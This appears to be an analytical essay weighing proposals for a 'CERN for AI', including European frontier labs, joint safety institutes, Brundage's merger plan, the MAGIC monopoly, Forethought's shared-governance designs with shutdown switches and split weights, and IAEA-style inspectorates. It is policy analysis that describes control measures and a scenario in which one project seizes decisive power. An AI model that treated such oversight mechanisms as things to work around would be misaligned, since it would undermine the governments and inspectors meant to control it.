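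This is largely fair as a description of how politicians have used the name. Sunak's government went on to found a national safety institute, and von der Leyen applied the label to data centres that would get most of their money from private investors. Supporters answer that nobody meant to copy CERN's statutes, and that the name stands for pooled money and high ambition. That is a reasonable way to use the comparison, but it sets a standard that projects can be checked against. The money announced for EFAI's start is of the same order as what CERN's members pay in a single year, and the private part has to last five years. The planned computing time would add resources worth $200–300 million a year, assuming a price of $2–3 per GPU-hour. EFAI is a substantial research lab by European standards, but it does not yet have the scale that the comparison with CERN implies.

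### Whether Europe should build at the frontier at all

Some of the best-known advocates of a more ambitious European AI policy focus on securing access to foreign models rather than developing European ones. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) describes guaranteed access to the most capable systems as crucial. It covers both options but concentrates on access to foreign models "because of the extremely high costs of a successful European frontier AI project". Its contributors include the Nobel laureate economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, though not every contributor endorses every part.

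They do want far more computing power in Europe. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say...* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives their target as 15 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity by 2030, up from about 5 per cent. Because the world's total keeps growing, Europe would have to more than triple its capacity. If the total doubled by 2030, Europe would need six times what it has now. Private data centres count towards the target, so Europe could reach it without founding a joint lab. Under the strategy, Europe would get bargaining power from the parts of the supply chain it already controls, above all the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips.

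Martens (2024) goes further, arguing in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* that European companies can raise productivity by building applications on existing models, which takes much less computing power and investment. The experts whom the European Commission consulted in 2026 were more worried about staying behind, and called weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier models. The two views are compatible as long as European companies can keep using the best foreign models.

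CFG warns that dependence on American or Chinese providers could expose Europe to data theft, restrictions on service and poor terms of trade, and it sees international pooling as the solution. That risk is the best argument for a joint frontier lab, because a contract with a company offers little protection if the company's government forbids it to deliver. But a European lab would remove only part of the risk, because it would still run on American-designed chips and would have to produce models good enough to replace the ones Europe had lost.

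CERN has gone to a private company for help with AI. On 15 October 2026 CERN and Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop a "Large Physics Model" trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists now use a chain of specialised programs to work out from detector signals which particles a collision produced. The new model would learn the whole chain, and could also flag unexpected signals and help to evaluate designs for future detectors. CERN would contribute its knowledge of physics, its large-scale computing and about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of stored collision data, and Mistral would contribute its experience of training large models. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, wants the results to serve the whole physics community. The partners have only declared an intention so far, but CERN has data for this task that no AI company can match, and the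 partners do not need to outspend Google to do it.

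## Would a CERN-like institution make advanced AI safer?

Like Gary Marcus, several groups of researchers turned to safety in 2023. They proposed international institutions to keep advanced AI under control, and some took CERN as their model. The proposals differ mainly in how much development they would take away from companies. The mildest would let companies keep all of it, while the most drastic would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one guarded facility.

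### A safety institute with borrowed models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project", a joint safety institute with its own computing power and engineers. It would study AI companies' models under agreements with those companies. The American and British governments, AI companies and civil-society groups could start it without a treaty, and more countries could join later. It would publish its safety findings. Members could get cheap licences for its other inventions, which would give countries a reason to join.

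Several of the authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models the institute would need. They say companies might refuse access because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or find out how the company trained it. The institute might also draw safety researchers away from the labs, where they can influence how colleagues build new systems. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, and access that depends on the type of research. Outsiders can test a model for dangerous abilities through an ordinary online connection. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, needs the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. Ho and colleagues leave open whether such an institute would be the best way to make progress.

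The same paper describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would buy or build leading AI systems and share them with countries that lack them. Governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for poorer countries, which also need infrastructure, training and local companies. They also worry about spreading dangerous technology, since a system that can find security flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude states with hostile aims, but these may be the states that most need a reason to accept the rules.

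Chatham House sees a role for a CERN-like body as a broker that could compare the safety of rival companies' models, which no single lab can do. Its intergovernmental status would protect it from political pressure. But it would learn of new developments late, and good researchers might not want to work behind the frontier. Large companies could also gain too much influence over it. Chatham House thinks CERN's Council offers some protection, because each member state has one vote. That rule stops one state from dominating the others, but it does little to limit the influence of a few companies that can withdraw the models the body studies.

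Chatham House also points out that some harms appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose, so research on the model alone will miss them. It calls a CERN for AI a credible way to advance parts of safety research, but warns that it could prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

### Brundage's plan to merge the leading labs

Miles Brundage was one of Ho's co-authors while he worked at OpenAI. His later plan for a single civilian project goes much further. He imagines a small coalition of companies and countries that grows until it leads the world in AI. He calls this the "5-4-5 Plan", after the top levels on three scales, which the project should reach in this order: level 5 for the security of model weights, level 4 for safety and level 5 for capability.

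A CERN for AI would start by securing chips and data centres. Brundage argues that today's biggest AI data centres are insecure and the secure ones are small. Demand for Nvidia's chips is so high that no single AI company can make it build strong protection into them, but governments could require it. They could also help build secure sites and have their own specialists test them by trying to break in.

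In the second step, companies would attack one another's models to find weaknesses, use AI to speed up safety research and agree on the tests a model must pass before anyone scales it up. The public would have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Brundage's example is accepting a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability.

Members would then pool chips, engineers and trade secrets to build systems far more intelligent than humans, which he considers the most dangerous step. Finally, the project would share the benefits by publishing scientific results, offering remote access and distributing weaker versions of its models.

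Brundage gives two practical arguments for merging. First, experts in AI safety and security are scattered across projects, so the best security engineer helps only one, and perhaps not the one with the most capable model. Second, merging would give developers more time. Companies of similar strength cannot easily stop to fix a safety problem, but a project far ahead of the rest can, and a reckless competitor could not overtake it just by skipping tests.

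The second argument is stronger, but it applies only once the merger has created a lead. The plan does not stop companies from enlarging their models in the meantime, and redesigning chips and building secure sites takes years. Without a separate limit on training, capability could reach level 5 long before security does.

Brundage suggests that rival companies might join because they prefer the project to harsh regulation or nationalisation, and that rival countries would gain access to the technology and a say in its use. Participants could increase their commitments gradually. For example, one company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3 per cent, and so on. Participants could also make pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed.

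He would counter rogue projects by using the coalition's larger supply of chips and talent, relying on intelligence services, and dividing technical secrets among staff so that no single leaker could reveal them all. He thinks the coalition's wider pool of researchers might keep it ahead even if China stayed outside and caught up in chips. To earn trust, the project would protect whistleblowers, investigate security incidents and replace leaders when necessary. He concedes that trust between the United States and China is very low, and he has no settled answer on military uses.

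The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, is a discouraging precedent because the Soviet Union rejected it. Brundage accepts that his plan might fail in the same way. He sees two differences: private companies, rather than the military, have developed AI, and its supply chain is easier to control because ASML is the only maker of one of the machines needed for advanced chips.

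### A legal monopoly, or a lab with an inspectorate

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop AI above a set level, with its member states banning everyone else from training such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The consortium would start by trying to build systems that match existing ones and are provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable; otherwise, it would stop and wait for new ideas. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same body and argues that a worldwide limit on computing power would let the consortium's researchers work without being drawn into a race.

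Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that cloud companies enforce a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run. Meta used about 38 times that many to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, and even DeepSeek-V3 took roughly three times the limit. The limit would therefore have stopped a good deal of ordinary commercial development.

The proposal acknowledges that the limit would also have to fall as methods improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a fifth every two years. After four years, the limit would have to be 25 times lower to exclude equally capable models. Fifty of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a training run at that lower limit in a little over three weeks, so inspectors would have to watch small companies and university labs as well as giant data centres. The proposal deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to such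 a ban.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a joint frontier lab alongside an inspectorate, a design that the Future of Life Institute funded with a $15,000 grant. The lab would share its models under the inspectorate's supervision. This is a better division of labour than MAGIC's, because a body that builds powerful AI should not be the only judge of its safety. The limits on chip imports give countries a reason to comply only while a few cooperating countries control the supply of chips, and Brundage notes that China is rapidly building its own supply chain.

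### Whether safety research needs a frontier lab

MAGIC argues for running a lab on the grounds that checks on finished systems come too late if dangerous abilities appear during training. An inspector with the power to halt a company's training run could deal with that problem without running a lab. Researchers need to train models themselves to learn how training produces a particular behaviour, but many such experiments use models well below the frontier.

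The remaining case concerns problems that only the most capable systems have. Researchers can study these at the companies if the companies let them in. Chatham House notes that the leading labs have voluntarily promised such access, but doubts how much the promises will mean without legal requirements. It cites aerospace as an industry where information-sharing is mandatory. A similar duty for AI companies would cost far less than the tens of billions of euros needed to catch up with them, and would give a joint safety institute most of what it lacks. A frontier lab for safety research makes more sense if governments cannot pass such a law, or if the companies' home countries refuse to let foreigners use it.

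### Openness and secret weights

CERN's duty to publish would be dangerous if applied to an AI lab. A lab that published its weights could not take them back, and anyone could then remove the safeguards.

The consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would give up almost all of CERN's openness. Its researchers would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet, sign secrecy agreements enforceable by prison and accept a ban on similar work after leaving. The consortium would vet research before sharing it, even with its own member countries. One reason for this secrecy is that safety work can also make AI more capable. For example, a method that gets the same ability from a smaller, easier-to-control network could also make the largest networks much more capable.

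Brundage wants to protect the model weights but thinks that keeping the project itself secret would do harm, because outside experts couldn't find mistakes in the security design and other countries would suspect an attempt to get ahead. He would let scientists worldwide study the leading models through special connections or on site, without giving them copies. This would preserve CERN's practice of hosting visiting teams, but not its duty to publish. His plan to divide up technical secrets would work against this openness, and he admits that it might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

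A joint safety institute has an easier choice about openness, because its main products are tests, explanations and warnings, most of which it can publish. It still has to withhold some details, such as the exact prompts that get a model to help with a weapon. An institution can share less as it builds more, so a joint frontier lab gives up more of CERN's openness than a safety institute.

### The risk of adding to the race

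Brundage and Hausenloy would reduce competition by merging or banning rival developers, but a public lab founded alongside the existing companies would add another competitor. Reddel and Pataki argue for such a lab in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations. They want trustworthy AI, but they also cite former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's warning that Europe may come to depend totally on foreign models. A lab meant both to build trustworthy AI and to prevent that dependence would be under pressure to release a competitive model before its safety researchers were satisfied.

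A lab well behind the leaders would at first have little effect on their behaviour. It would intensify the race more if it came close to them, or if it published methods that they could use on their much larger computers. MAGIC's rule of matching existing systems safely before going further would reduce this danger, and a public lab could adopt it without a worldwide ban. Its governments would then have to accept that the lab might stay behind for years.

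A merger can also speed up AI. Forethought is a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI. Its working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) recommends that the project train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise use. The aim is to give the project a large enough lead to pause at critical moments, even if only for a few months at a time. The note acknowledges that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. The trade-off is risky because the faster progress is nearly certain, while the pauses depend on politicians agreeing to them later.

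### Control and shared ownership

If one project gets far ahead, the people in charge of it may gain enormous power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build an AI far beyond human ability might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. It calls this speculative but plausible. To address this risk, Brundage proposes pooling the technology while spreading control over it. Many countries and groups would have to approve important decisions, and people chosen at random could make some of them, because they would have no company or government to protect.

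Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes a more detailed model from Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications system. According to the paper, the United States and its allies signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. CERN's founders took more than twice as long. The Americans started with about 60 per cent of the votes but needed allied support for important decisions, and a new agreement in 1973 capped their share at 40 per cent. Members invested money and earned a return, while private companies built the satellites. Unlike CERN, Intelsat offers a precedent for sharing a commercial technology. However, AGI has much greater military importance, and governments own far less of the technology than they did in the 1960s.

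In the 2026 note, Forethought applies this to AI. The United States would hold 52 per cent and eight other founding members, not including France, would hold 15 per cent between them, with the rest reserved for other countries and investors. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. The second condition is essential because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all the shares on sale, the United States would have just over two-thirds of the votes that count and could meet the first condition alone. Each founder's leaders would also have access to a switch that shuts down the project's data centres, and would hold part of the encrypted weights if that proves technically possible. Half of the data centres would be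 in the United States, so the arrangement depends on safeguards that the host government could not disable.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people, funds and governments around the world buy voting shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to nationalise the companies. Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than any new international body, which might take years to agree on and struggle to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

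Bostrom also considers share ownership fairer than a project run by the United States alone. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 and an American project at 0.96, even if all Americans had an equal stake. Share ownership has no such advantage over an international project. The nine founders in Forethought's plan have around 9 per cent of the world's people, and if those people all had an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.91. Bostrom's better argument is that his model could be set up faster, since much of it already exists.

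### CERN or IAEA first

In 2026 some safety advocates called a CERN for AI a distraction. They argued that the version governments might fund, a new lab trying to catch up, would do little for safety. They thought a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause would help much more, but they did not expect the companies to agree to merge. They wanted governments first to adopt binding red lines, meaning things that no AI developer or user may do, and then to create an IAEA-style body to check compliance.

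The argument's two premises are that catastrophic risks may be only months or a few years away, and that safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, and much less from a lack of research. If the first is wrong, there is time for a research institution that takes a decade to mature, and no need to choose between the two bodies. If the second is wrong, inspectors could lack a reliable way to tell whether a model is safe, and a joint safety institute should come early to develop the tests. Even if both premises are right, some of this research is necessary, since a ban on AI that helps to make biological weapons requires a way to measure how much a model helps.

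The advocates say that agreements normally come before institutions, and cite nuclear arms control as one example. That example fits poorly because the IAEA began work in 1957, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the agency's inspections a general duty for countries without nuclear weapons, opened for signature only in 1968.

Red lines have considerable support. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reports that more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and two former presidents, signed a call for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so as of early December.

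An inspectorate also has limits. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, argues that such a body could not by itself prevent international crises over AI. The IAEA had been monitoring Iran's uranium enrichment for years when Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, suggests that a government might order an advanced system to design new biological or cyber weapons. Inspectors who only count chips would not notice, because the data centre would look the same.

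Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supports both kinds of institution. He has said that the world will at some point need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research, and he has also called for an equivalent of the IAEA. OpenAI's Sam Altman also backs an IAEA-style body, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has said he can imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement. Such statements have little consequence for the companies until a government proposes a specific limit. Combining the two institutions makes sense because researchers could develop the tests that inspectors use, but Hassabis has not said which should come first. Advocates of red lines fear that governments will found the laboratory, which is easier to sell to voters than a ban, and leave the inspectorate for later.
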